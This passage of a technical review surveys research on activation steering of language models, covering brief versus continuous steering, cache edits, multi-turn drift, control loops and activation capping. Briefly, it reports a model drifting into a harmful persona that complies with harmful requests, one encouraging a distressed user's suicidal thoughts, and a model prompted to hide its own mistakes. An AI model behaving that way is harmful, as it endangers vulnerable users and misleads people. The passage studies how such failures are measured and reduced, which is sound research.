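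The formula is exact only if steering does not change the attention weights. Suppose that adding the vector at strength 1 raises a token's attention score by 2. Steering the first token at strength 0.25 then raises its score by 0.5 and its weight before normalization from 0.4 to 0.66. Its share of the attention rises from 40% to 52%, so the output receives 0.13 units of the vector instead of 0.1. Steering all four tokens equally would not cause this error, because their shares would stay the same.

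On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared steering at 128 tokens with steering at one token at several strengths. The attention outputs in the two cases were closest on average when the single-token strength was β*.

Even so, matching attention does not guarantee matching behaviour. Each new query produces different attention weights, so a steering strength that matches attention at the second word of a reply may not match it at the fiftieth. Continuous steering also adds the vector directly to the current token, which changes that token's query and everything the higher layers compute from it. Once the two versions produce different words, they continue from different texts.

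Matching continuous steering perfectly might not be desirable, because it could reproduce the damage that continuous steering does to the model's other abilities. Zhu and Zhu therefore chose steering strengths by testing the model's behaviour instead of using the formula.

### One token, five tokens or the whole reply

Their method, Prefix Steering, starts at the last prompt token and stops after a fixed number of tokens. One-token steering edits only the last prompt token, and five-token steering also edits the first four tokens of the reply. Full steering continues to the end. Zhu and Zhu compared the three on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. There were five tasks:

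- responding safely to harmful requests
- replying positively to negative text
- replying politely to impolite text
- ending a maths solution with the answer in a box
- ending a maths solution with the answer in plain text

For the first three tasks, the researchers measured how much steering harmed the model's performance by its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. For the last two, they used its accuracy on the maths problems themselves. They tried both simple addition and COAST, which turns an activation to a chosen angle from the steering direction without changing its length.

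They chose layers and strengths on 50 separate examples, selecting the settings that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability score. When they compared durations on OLMo 3 7B, they used a separate strength for each duration, so short steering did not perform worse simply because it was weaker.

Brief steering often kept much of the control of full steering while preserving more of the model's capability. Steering for five tokens gave stronger control than steering for one, but generally preserved less capability. For safety on OLMo 3 7B, steering beyond five tokens added only a little control and reduced accuracy further. Full steering gave the strongest control in some cases.

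How steering compared with a written prompt depended on the task. Prompts worked well for positive replies, polite replies and boxed answers, but steering had stronger control over safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to put maths answers in a box, so a request for plain text has to overcome that tendency.

The comparison may have been slightly unfair to full steering. It tested simple addition only at strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical length of an activation. A vector that acts at every token probably needs finer adjustment than one that acts once, so an intermediate strength might have narrowed the gap.

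Still, the results suggest that how long steering lasts often matters less than one might expect, as long as it covers the start of the reply. They do not show that the start is the best time to steer, because Zhu and Zhu did not test a short burst later in the reply.

### Formatting an answer after the reasoning

A model's first few words can determine whether it refuses, so safety tasks are a weak test of how long steering's effect lasts. The formatting tasks are a better test because the model has to work through a problem before the format matters. Zhu and Zhu computed the steering direction from 50 problems by subtracting activations without a formatting instruction from activations with one. They tested it on 400 other problems, allowing up to 4,096 tokens per reply.

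The model that judged the replies accepted only those whose last line had the required form, such as "The answer is 12". Steering the first one or five tokens still influenced that line, well after the steering had ended.

Either route could explain this. The direction comes from the presence of an instruction, so the cache may hold something like a compressed copy of the instruction, which the model can attend to when it reaches the answer. Or the steering may have changed the opening of the solution, and the model may have kept that style to the end. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments do not identify which route produces the effect.

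### Moving a single edit later

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* provides some of the missing evidence with its single-step edits, which worked best early in the reply. Even a small delay removed most of the effect of editing one feature, and accuracy quickly approached the level without steering. When ten features were edited, the effect declined gradually with delay, and the replies were longer.

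The study's explanation is that one feature can trigger reasoning if it acts early, while several features are needed to sustain it. The size of the edit could be another reason. Editing ten features probably changes the activation more than editing one, and a larger change may pull the model away from an answer it has already begun. An experiment that made the one-feature and ten-feature edits equally large would help separate these explanations.

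The effect of timing also depends on how long the reply is. Because the prompt asked for only the answer, some replies ended after about three tokens, so an edit at step 10 could not affect them. When the maths tutor writes a page, an edit can start later and still affect the reply. In Vitenko's test on longer answers, even steering that began after 1,024 tokens made a large difference.

Starting to reason does not guarantee a correct answer either. In another test, the researchers suppressed 25 of these features in Qwen3-4B throughout a step-by-step solution. The average length rose from 421 to 479 tokens, but accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%. Suppressing that many features might damage any model, but the result shows that a long solution can look like reasoning and still be wrong.

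### Strength that fades

Steering can also fade out instead of stopping abruptly. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used the formula

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

where t counts tokens from the start of the reply, α is the initial strength, and ω and k control how fast it falls. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strengths at the first five tokens are 400, 119, 50, 26 and 15. Those five tokens receive about 94% of all the strength the schedule would ever apply, so it closely resembles five-token steering. (Xie also rescales each edited activation to its original length, so the actual changes are less uneven than these numbers.)

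Constant steering at high strength made the model repeat "Since Since Since". A lower constant strength kept some accuracy but still did worse than fading. Slow fading (k = 1 or 2) did worse than faster fading (k = 3 or 4).

Xie found that replies under one type of steering consistently began with "If" in a small Gemma model and "First" in a larger one. The table compares the share of school-maths questions the models got right with steering and with one word added to the prompt instead.

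| Model and type of direction | With steering | With one added word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, single feature | 16.8% | 16.4% ("Since") |
| Gemma-2-2B, average difference | 12.1% | 15.1% ("If") |
| Gemma-2-9B, single feature | 49.1% | 48.7% ("to") |
| Gemma-2-9B, average difference | 53.4% | 53.9% ("First") |

Without either, the scores were 5.8% for the small model and 22.3% for the larger one. In three of the four rows, one ordinary word raised the score by almost exactly as much as steering did, and in the fourth it raised the score more. This is good evidence that the first word can account for most of the effect on this task. Even where the averages match, the models could have answered different questions correctly.

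A single word does not always have as much effect as steering. When Xie steered Gemma-2-9B-it towards JSON, a data format, 97.6% of its replies were valid JSON. All of them began with "fastjson", but adding that word to the prompt without steering worked less well. However, this steering stayed constant throughout the reply, so its advantage could come from the later edits, and the result is only weak evidence about brief steering.

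Zhu and Zhu compared Prefix Steering with fading and adaptive schedules on OLMo 3 7B. Some alternatives gave stronger control in several settings, but none consistently improved both control and capability. Their exponential schedule faded much more slowly than Xie's, keeping 96% of its strength after five tokens and 37% after 128. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether a rapid fade is better than a sudden stop.

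### A single edit to the cache

Belitsky and colleagues used a different kind of brief intervention, a one-time edit to the cache at one prompt position in every layer. They made the vectors for this edit by comparing prompts whose examples contained worked reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only the answer.

They also added a neutral token, such as a line break, after the edited position. The model computes its first word from the activation at this token, so the edit can influence that word only through attention to the cache. In Prefix Steering, the model computes the first word from the edited activation itself. The cache experiment shows that the cache can start an effect, but not that the cache alone sustains it, because the generated text can help sustain the effect after the first word.

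Across four benchmarks, the edit lengthened Llama-3.1-8B's replies from an average of 156 tokens to 297. In a smaller test on 20 questions, vectors made from different styles of reasoning produced a step-by-step structure in 95% of a 360-million-parameter model's replies and an analogical structure in 90%. A less common style, with labelled premises and inferences, appeared in only 15%.

Accuracy changed less. Across six models and four benchmarks, the cache edit scored higher than continuous activation steering in 19 of 24 comparisons, often by only a point or two. On school maths, each method scored higher for three models. For Qwen2-0.5B, continuous steering raised accuracy from 17.4% to 23.8%, while the cache edit raised it only to 18.0%. For Phi-4-mini, continuous steering lowered accuracy from 77.9% to 75.9%, while the cache edit raised it to 78.5%.

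The school-maths gains were tiny compared with those from editing one feature in Llama-3.1-8B, probably because the starting accuracies differed. Belitsky and colleagues let their version of that model explain its work, and it already got 76.3% right without steering. The prompt in the feature-editing experiment told the model not to explain, which kept its accuracy at 24.5%, so steering could gain a lot by undoing that instruction.

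A single cache edit has the practical advantage of adding almost no time per token. On one graphics processor, cache steering took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as no steering, while continuous steering took about 15.

### Recovery while steering continues

A short intervention can have a lasting effect, but McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that a continuous one does not always keep control for as long as it runs. They asked five models to explain simple things, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering every token of the reply towards an unrelated topic. They adjusted the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100.

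In one reply, Llama-3.3-70B explained probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A judging model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75, although steering was still active and the second attempt included an irrelevant law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of replies and improved its answer in 3.8% of all replies. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, each improved their answers in less than 1% of replies. No restarts occurred in 7,892 replies without steering. Only one large model was tested, so the difference may come from its training or architecture rather than its size. The count also excludes recoveries that were not explicit in the text.

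McKenzie and colleagues then looked for features that responded differently depending on whether a reply matched its question. They found 26 in Llama-3.3-70B and held them at zero during steering. Successful recoveries fell from 3.8% to 2.8% of replies. Doing the same to random features with similar activity gave 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original rate. On 20 new prompts, the rate started at 5.0% and fell by between 30% and 45%. The features evidently contribute to recovery, but most recoveries still happened without them.

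The generated text seems to explain much of the effect. McKenzie and colleagues copied the off-topic openings of recovered replies into a fresh, unsteered run of the model. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, versus 2% to 3% under steering in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, versus about half under steering. So the off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, and continued steering makes a successful restart less likely.

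They also tested whether on-topic text alone could keep the model on topic afterwards. Under continued steering, the average relevance score was 8.7 with no helpful opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening written without steering, and 54.5 for the model's own text after a correction. On-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement. The model's particular correction may work better as context than a generic opening, or internal features may also help. The comparison may also favour the corrections, because they came from replies in which the model had recovered, while the generic openings were not selected in this way.

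## Steering over many turns

A developer who wants the maths tutor to stay brief could steer every reply in the conversation. The tutor might then stay brief to the end, go back to long answers despite the steering, or stay brief while its text breaks down into repetition. The first and third outcomes could get the same score for brevity, so a test has to measure the behaviour and the quality of the text separately.

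### How edits build up in the cache

The key-value cache keeps the altered keys and values of every steered token. After a few steered replies, these tokens make up most of the context. The next token gets the steering vector directly, then gets more of it by attending to the earlier steered tokens, which is called cache contamination.

A simplified calculation shows how it can grow. Suppose the direct edit has size 1, attention is uniform, and each higher layer adds to every token a fraction c of the average shift in the tokens before it. If a share p of the context was steered, then after K layers

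shift of a newly steered token = 1 + p × ((1 + c)^K − 1)

With c = 0.1 and K = 10, the shift is 1 when none of the context was steered and 2.6 when all of it was. This increase has the same effect as the developer more than doubling the steering strength. Real layers normalise activations and may cancel part of the shift, so these numbers are only an illustration.

The shift stops growing once p is close to 1, which takes only a few rounds if the replies are much longer than the user's messages. If the text keeps getting worse after that, the cause is more likely the wording of the earlier replies, because a repetitive reply in the history gives the model an example to copy.

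Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Prompt-Activation Duality* that editing the residual stream at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns. They instead intervened in attention, using a gate to select which tokens to steer. This improved coherence drift, the change in coherence over the conversation, from −18.6 to −1.9, and raised trait expression at turn 10 from 78.0 to 93.1.

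Under ordinary steering, the trait was still present at turn 10, but the text had deteriorated. Reducing the steering strength would probably have made the text more coherent but weakened the trait, whereas this method improved both. Either of its two changes could have helped. A gate leaves fewer steered tokens in the cache, and an intervention in attention can depend on the current query, as a prompt's influence does. The overall figures do not show how much each change contributed.

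### Edits only at paragraph breaks

Vitenko looked for the same build-up in single long answers and found almost none. The steering was meant to stop the model from opening paragraphs with doubts such as "Wait", and it acted only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer, or 3–5% of the tokens.

In a test on 120 questions, steering reduced the share of paragraphs that opened with a doubt, and the effect lasted into the later paragraphs. The share was 41.8% without steering and 0.4% with it in the 6th to 10th paragraphs, and 46.8% and zero in the 31st to 50th. With a random vector of the same length added at the same places, the share in the later paragraphs was 43.1%. The steered answers did not become more repetitive towards the end. The figures for the later paragraphs are less certain because steering shortened the answers, so fewer of them reached that point.

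Vitenko measured the cache more directly by rerunning identical answers with and without the edits. The edits multiplied the probability of tokens right after a steered break by a median of 793. Of the 1.9 million other tokens, only 30 became more than ten times as likely.

The density of the edits could explain why this result differs from Kang and colleagues'. In the formula above, steering 4% of the context raises the shift on a new steered token from 1 to only 1.06. Vitenko also suggests this explanation but did not test it by steering more tokens. The two studies differ in other ways, including the steering direction and the measure of harm. The rerun also kept the text fixed, so it could not detect small changes that grow by leading the model to write different words.

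### Steering and prompting over 20 rounds

If density alone explained the damage, methods that edit the same tokens should do similar amounts of it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* offers a test of this, because most of its steering methods use the same code to add a vector at every generated token. The cache also kept the steered states from one round to the next.

Each method steered Qwen3-8B through 30 conversations of 20 rounds, and all methods used the same opening requests and follow-up questions. The aim was to work a concept, such as islands or drug regulation, into every reply. A judging model gave each reply one rating from 0 to 2 for the concept and another for fluency, and the table counts ratings of at least 1. Each pair of figures covers the first three rounds and the last three.

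| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91%, 71% | 100%, 100% | 91%, 71% |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95%, 98% | 98%, 83% | 93%, 80% |
| Difference of averages | 51%, 50% | 65%, 13% | 36%, 10% |
| RepE (main direction of contrast) | 30%, 34% | 39%, 6% | 15%, 2% |
| PCA (main directions within the concept) | 9%, 4% | 100%, 100% | 9%, 4% |
| No intervention | 2%, 2% | 100%, 100% | 2%, 2% |

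The behaviour faded with the system prompt, but the text stayed fluent. When the model was steered with the difference of averages, the concept was as common at the end as at the start, so the steering looks stable in the first column, but most replies had collapsed into repetition.

Contrastive covariance steering, which removes variation shared with other concepts from the vector, comes closest to lasting control. It ended nine points ahead of the prompt on the combined measure. However, its failures were worse, with 17% of its late replies rated 0 for fluency (incomprehensible or repetitive), compared with none under the prompt. Under the prompt, 29% of replies were fluent but left out the concept, and a developer might well prefer that kind of failure.

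All four vector methods edited every generated token, yet the share of fluent replies at the end ranged from 6% to 100%, so the frequency of edits cannot alone determine the damage. Strength may account for some of the range, since the researchers tuned it separately for each method, and the vectors with perfect fluency barely steered the model. They also chose the strength using only the first reply. A setting just weak enough for one reply could become too strong if the effect builds up over later ones. The researchers suggest that conversations longer than 20 rounds may need steering that weakens over time.

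### Role vectors over 30 rounds

A longer comparison found no clear advantage for steering. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, gave two models six occupational roles, including a cashier and a corporate lawyer. They made a vector for each role by subtracting the model's activations under a default prompt from its activations on the same questions under a prompt that assigned the role.

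An answer counted as a success if a judging model gave it full marks for the role and it was coherent. In single answers, the vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 9.3% to 32.0%, while the role prompt reached about 35% and the two together about 42%. These rates were low because most of the questions had nothing to do with the role's occupation. On Llama-3.1-8B, the vector added at most 7 percentage points, and the prompt did about 20 points better than the vector.

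The long test ran each method on the same model and the same 18 conversations of 30 rounds each. The strength of each vector stayed constant from start to finish. The role score runs from 0 to 3.

| Model and method | Role score, rounds 1–5 and 26–30 | Change | Success in rounds 26–30, relative to the prompt | Replies cut off, rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompt | 2.37, 2.19 | −0.18 | – | 35.0% |
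| Qwen, vector | 2.42, 2.32 | −0.10 | +13.3 points | 8.9% |
| Qwen, vector with kept history | 2.39, 2.27 | −0.12 | +7.8 points | 23.3% |
| Qwen, prompt and vector | 2.62, 2.21 | −0.41 | +2.2 points | 46.1% |
| Llama, prompt | 2.44, 2.11 | −0.33 | – | 21.1% |
| Llama, vector | 2.16, 2.03 | −0.13 | −4.4 points | 3.3% |
| Llama, vector with kept history | 2.18, 1.91 | −0.27 | −6.7 points | 3.3% |
| Llama, prompt and vector | 2.44, 2.24 | −0.20 | +11.1 points | 23.9% |

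The role faded to some extent under every method. On Qwen, the vector's decline was not reliably slower than the prompt's (p = 0.071). Adding the vector to the prompt gave the best start, but the combination declined significantly faster than the prompt alone and ended at about the same level. On Llama, the vector did decline more slowly, but it started much lower, with a first-round success rate of 11.1% compared with 44.4% for the prompt.

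The vector's 13-point lead in five late rounds of Qwen's conversations is only suggestive, because Sampedro Mazon and colleagues chose those rounds after seeing the first results. They also counted replies that reached the length limit as failures, and many more prompted replies than steered ones reached it. The lead remained when they excluded those replies.

The "kept history" rows test for cache contamination. In the ordinary vector condition, the program reprocesses the earlier conversation without steering before each new reply, so earlier steering can affect the reply only through the words it produced. In the kept history condition, the program reuses the cache it built while steering the earlier answers. Both conditions use the same vector at the same strength.

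Keeping the steered cache did not reliably change the rate of decline on either model (p = 0.66 for Qwen and 0.33 for Llama). It may still do some harm, since Llama's role score fell twice as far with the kept cache and more of Qwen's late replies reached the length limit, but 18 conversations are too few to tell these differences from chance.

This is the best evidence that dense editing doesn't always ruin a conversation, since the vector acted on nearly every generated token. However, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues had picked strengths that kept single answers coherent. In the long test, the vector alone was 25% as long as a typical activation on Qwen and 15% on Llama. Vitenko's vector was as long as the activation but acted on few tokens. Density probably matters mainly when the edit is also strong or its direction is harmful.

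One could test this by adding the same vector at the same strength at every token, at every tenth token, or only at paragraph breaks. Each version would run twice, once with the steered cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the text. If how often the vector is added matters because of its effect on the cache, the difference between the two runs should grow as the vector is added more often.

### Strong expression that recedes

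A behaviour can also look stable in the first reply and be mostly gone by the second. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) instructed or steered a model towards one of two opposing values, such as self-direction and security, while another model, playing the user, pushed towards the same value or the opposite one. In one type of scenario, personal autonomy conflicted with social expectations.

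They tracked ten rounds of conversation using a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates how strongly the activations represent each value. They ran the finished text through the model again without steering, so that the steering vector would not directly affect the measurement. Their measure was the score for self-direction minus the score for security.

When the system prompt favoured self-direction and the user favoured security, Qwen3-14B started at 2.10, dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second round, and stayed there. Llama-3.1-70B declined more gradually, from 1.13 to 0.40, while Llama-3.1-8B held steady. All three models still favoured self-direction on average over the ten rounds, so the decline in two of the models isn't visible in the averages.

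Much of Qwen's drop was unrelated to the system prompt, though. Qwen answered the user's first message, which was the same in every condition, with strong self-direction even without instructions. The table shows the change from the first round to the last, and the user pushed towards security throughout.

| Model | No intervention | System prompt | System prompt with reminders | Steering vector |
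|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −1.18 | −1.96 | −1.67 | −1.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.09 | +0.29 | +0.45 | −0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.03 | −0.73 | −0.27 | −0.10 |

Without any intervention, Qwen's score fell by 1.18, which is 60% of the fall under the system prompt. The remaining 0.78 is a fairer estimate of how much the prompt's effect faded. By the same calculation, the steering vector's effect on Qwen faded by only 0.17. Llama-3.1-70B shows a similar contrast, but on Llama-3.1-8B the prompt's effect faded less than the vector's.

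These replies stayed coherent, but steering the other way, towards security, reduced coherence when the user also pushed towards security. Coherence was 25.0 out of 100 for Qwen, 28.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and 79.3 for Llama-3.1-70B, compared with scores between 80 and 93 for the same user without steering. The steered models repeated themselves until they reached the token limit. Reducing the steering strength when the activations already pointed in the intended direction raised the scores to 46.3, 74.1 and 84.2, which lessened the loss of coherence but did not prevent it.

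The direction of steering that made the text worse also depended on the model. When Liscio and colleagues tested a second pair of values, steering towards power made Qwen's text worse, while steering towards universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, made the Llama models' text worse. They used the same strength and timing for both directions, so neither can explain why only one direction made each model's text worse.

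The probe scores probably overstate the effect of steering somewhat. Liscio and colleagues built the steering vectors from the same texts they used to train the probe, so steered text may contain the very features the probe detects. Text that repeats one phrase about security can also score high without being a useful reply. The coherence score must therefore also be high for a high probe score at round 10 to show that the behaviour lasted.

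### Changing the style partway through

Persistence becomes a problem when the developer wants different behavior. Liu and colleagues changed the requested style midway through a conversation and tested every method on the same 204 cases, built from 34 scenarios. As in their earlier scores, the prompt matched the new style least well on both models, and their own method, which stores a text's keys and values, did best on Qwen3-30B.

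The quality of the replies ran the other way. A judging model gave these averages:

| Method | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 8.54 | 7.58 |
| Steering vector | 8.44 | 7.34 |
| Stored keys and values | 7.75 | 7.00 |

On Qwen, the stored text lowered quality by about 0.8 points compared with the prompt, while the vector lowered it by only 0.1. The vector therefore looks like a reasonable compromise for a mid-conversation change on both models, although on Qwen it matched the new style much less closely than the stored text did. These scores are averages over the replies after the change, so they do not show whether quality fell further as the conversation continued.

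Liu and colleagues keep the stored text in a bank separate from the conversation's own cache, so a developer can swap banks without rewriting the conversation or leaving an old instruction beside a new one. However, replies written under the old bank remain in the history, and the model can still copy their style.

Another of their tests measured how well each method maintained a style after increasing amounts of text in the opposite style. On Qwen, the prompt's effect weakened as this text got longer. The vector's effect was more stable, and the stored text held up best on the two hardest styles, dismissive and anxious, though its effect on the dismissive style also declined.

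### Replaying a stored edit in a later session

Within a conversation, the cache and the earlier replies can both prolong an effect. A new session has neither, so Jumle used new sessions to test what a vector can do by itself. A sentence that tells a model something about a user changes the model's activations on the messages that follow. Jumle stored that change as a vector, together with a record of the conversation's topic, and added the vector in a later session when the topic matched. It ran the same later prompts with the vector, with the original sentence in the context, and with neither.

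The vector did not preserve facts in a form the models could use. As Jumle's earlier example of the dog's name showed, a stronger vector mostly made the models repeat the word. The vector pointed clearly to the name only in the last sixth of the network, where the model selects its next word, so it stored a word to say rather than a fact to reason with. It never improved the models' accuracy on yes/no questions about the user, whereas the models reached 94% with the fact in the context.

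Broad preferences, such as being vegetarian or on a tight budget, did better because they push many different answers the same way. Jumle scored coherent replies as 1 if they fitted the preference and −1 if they went against it, and scored anything else as 0. The table shows the average gain over no memory and the share of incoherent replies.

| Model | Gain with the sentence in context | Gain with the vector, α = 1 | Incoherent without memory | Incoherent with the vector, α = 2 |
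|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.72 | 0.20 | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 3% | 41% |

At α = 1, some of the preference carried over, though far less than with the sentence in the context. At α = 2, the replies used even more words that fitted the preference, but about half of them were incoherent. In the long conversations, too, the behaviour remained visible while the text became incoherent. The exact point of failure depends on the judge. Three models from other families judged coherence more leniently, and by their majority vote the gain at α = 2 was still 0.36 for the smaller model and 0.28 for the larger one.

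A preference that carries over can still be reversed, as in Jumle's jazz example. On the same scale, a vector made by subtracting the opposite statement moved replies away from the disliked thing by 0.23 and 0.25, while one made by subtracting similar dislikes moved them towards it by 0.38 and 0.37.

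## Using signals from the model to decide when to steer

Constant steering pushes every token the same way, even when the model is already doing what the developer wants. A control loop steers only when a measurement calls for it. For the maths tutor, a program could repeat four steps at every token:

1. Measure the activation h by its projection onto a direction u that stands for brevity. The projection, h · u, is a single number that says how far h points that way.
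2. Compare this score with a threshold τ.
3. If the score is below τ, add the steering vector.
4. Let the model write the token, then measure again at the next one.

Leins and colleagues used the same principle to trigger messages, but they measured only once every four turns, and the triggered messages had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule. A loop that runs at every token can respond much sooner.

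### Missed cases and needless edits

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 of the tutor's paragraphs for brevity. The 900 concise paragraphs average 60 and the 100 rambling ones average 40. Scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10.

| Edit paragraphs that score below | Rambling paragraphs missed | Concise paragraphs edited needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 of 100 | 20 of 900 |
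| 50 | 16 of 100 | 143 of 900 |
| 60 | 2 of 100 | 450 of 900 |

Raising the threshold catches more rambling but also leads to more needless edits of concise paragraphs. Even at 50, the halfway point, 143 of the 227 edits are needless, because concise paragraphs are so much more common. The numbers also depend on the subject. If concise paragraphs about geometry averaged 50 instead of 60, half of them would be edited at a threshold of 50.

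### The same number of edits on different tokens

*Right Token, Right Time* tests how much the choice of tokens to steer matters by varying only that choice and keeping the direction, layer, strength and share of steered tokens (the budget) fixed. The researchers steered two models without chat training, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, to make their continuations of short texts less toxic, more fearful or sadder. They built each direction from the ten sparse-autoencoder features most characteristic of the relevant kind of text.

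Their simpler method, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), steers tokens that score below a threshold. They set the threshold on separate examples so that CFP steers the intended share of tokens.

The second method, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. It first converts the score to ŝ, the number of standard deviations above its average, and then computes

e_t = s* − ŝ_t

ē_t = (1 − β) ē_{t−1} + β e_t

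p_t = p_0 + κ_p e_t + κ_i ē_t

Here s* is the target score, e is the shortfall at the current token, and ē is a running average of past shortfalls. The program steers token t with probability p_t, which is kept between 0 and 1. The researchers used s* = 0.75, κ_p = 1 and κ_i = 0.2. With β = 0.2, the average covers roughly the last five tokens. They adjusted p_0 to meet the budget.

With these settings, the memory makes only a small difference. If a token falls 0.5 short after a run of tokens on target, ē is 0.1 and the probability rises by 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.52. If the shortfall has lasted for many tokens, ē is 0.5 and the probability rises by 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

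Both methods measure and edit at layer 16. An edit there changes only the layers above it, so it can't affect layer 16 at later tokens through the cache. Steering can therefore change the next score only by changing which words the model writes.

A loop like this could overreact and swing back and forth. To study the risk, the researchers assumed a linear response:

ŝ_{t+1} = φ ŝ_t + (1 − φ) b + g m_t + noise

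In this model, φ is how much of the score carries over to the next token, b is the level without steering, g is the effect of steering one token, and m is 1 if the program steered it and 0 otherwise. They proved that the loop settles down if

0 ≤ φ − gκ_p < 1 and gκ_i < (2 − β)(1 + φ − gκ_p) / β

The average shortfall that remains is

e = ((1 − φ)(s* − b) − g p_0) / (1 − φ + g(κ_p + κ_i))

For example, with φ = 0.8 and g = 0.3, the denominator is 0.5 without memory and 0.56 with it, so memory reduces the remaining shortfall by 11%. This holds only if p_0 is fixed. In the experiments, p_0 changed to keep the budget equal, so the formula can't be used to predict which method should perform better.

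At equal budgets, CFP and CLABS had the largest effects for both models and all three aims. At the smallest budgets, their effects were two to three times those of steering random tokens or tokens where the model was uncertain. Steering about half the tokens towards fear or sadness with CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering all of them. The table shows what each part of CLABS contributed when up to half of Gemma's tokens could be steered.

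| How the program chose the tokens | Reduction in toxicity | Perplexity (8.4 without steering) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| By the running average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| By the current score only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| By both (CLABS) | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Choosing the tokens well doubled the effect and did less damage to the text. Most of the gain came from the current score. Memory added 0.03, not much more than the variation between runs (0.02).

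Better token selection also did less harm to replies to general requests. When half of Gemma's tokens were steered away from toxicity, GPT-5 mini preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one 57% of the time for CFP, 56% for CLABS and 50% for random selection. When every token was steered, it preferred the steered reply 43% of the time.

This is strong evidence that timing within a response matters, because the vector was the same throughout. However, an equal number of edits did not guarantee an equal amount of steering. After each edit, the program limited the projection onto the steering direction to between 0 and 40. With Gemma's strength of 30 for fear, a token already at 35 could move by only 5, while a token at 5 could move by the full 30. Editing the least aligned tokens may therefore have produced more steering with the same number of edits. The test also used only single continuations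 of at most 128 tokens, so we don't know whether the advantage would last through a conversation.

### Capping activations along the Assistant Axis

Detecting drift in a conversation requires a direction in the model's activations that tracks it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built one for the default persona of chat models. They had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role had five system prompts and the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judging model picked out the replies that were fully in character, and the researchers averaged their activations to get one vector per role. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation in its default persona minus the average of these role vectors.

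They then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Typical triggers were emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature.

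The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. So a reply's position seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before, although the latest message also reflects the conversation so far. In one conversation, Qwen had taken on the role of a broker of inside information. A series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards the Assistant, and it then refused the next harmful request in half the attempts.

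Activation capping sets a minimum for the projection onto the axis:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 10, the edit adds 3 units of v when the projection is 7 and nothing when it is 12. Lu and colleagues tried several thresholds and chose the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, which they describe as close to the Assistant's own average. If so, many ordinary replies will fall slightly below the minimum, but capping will barely change them because it adds only the shortfall. They applied capping at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

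The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same kinds of tests.

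The evidence from longer conversations is more limited. It comes from replaying a few conversations that had gone wrong, with the same user messages but with capping switched on. In one, an unsteered Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The replays show that capping can prevent such failures, but a few selected cases cannot establish how often it does. The replays also reused the original user messages, although real users would have responded differently to the new replies.

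### Moving only the tokens below a boundary

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared selective with uniform steering over several turns. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to hide its own mistakes or to be dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. For each trait, they trained a simple classifier on activations from good and bad replies. The classifier supplied the steering direction and a boundary m between the two groups.

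Their two selective methods leave a token alone if its projection ρ is above m. Below it, Steer-to-Target-Projection moves the token to a fixed target. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection reflects it across the boundary, with a strength α:

ρ′ = ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

The table shows where each kind of edit would put three tokens if the boundary were 10.

| Edit | Token at 2 | Token at 9 | Token at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
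| Uniform, adding 5 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| Capping at 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Moving to a target of 20 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Mirroring with α = 1 | 18 | 11 | 12 |

A false alarm on a token just below the boundary does little harm with capping or mirroring, but the target method still moves the token all the way to the target. That move was large in practice, since the setting chosen for honesty put the target 36 standard deviations above the average honest reply.

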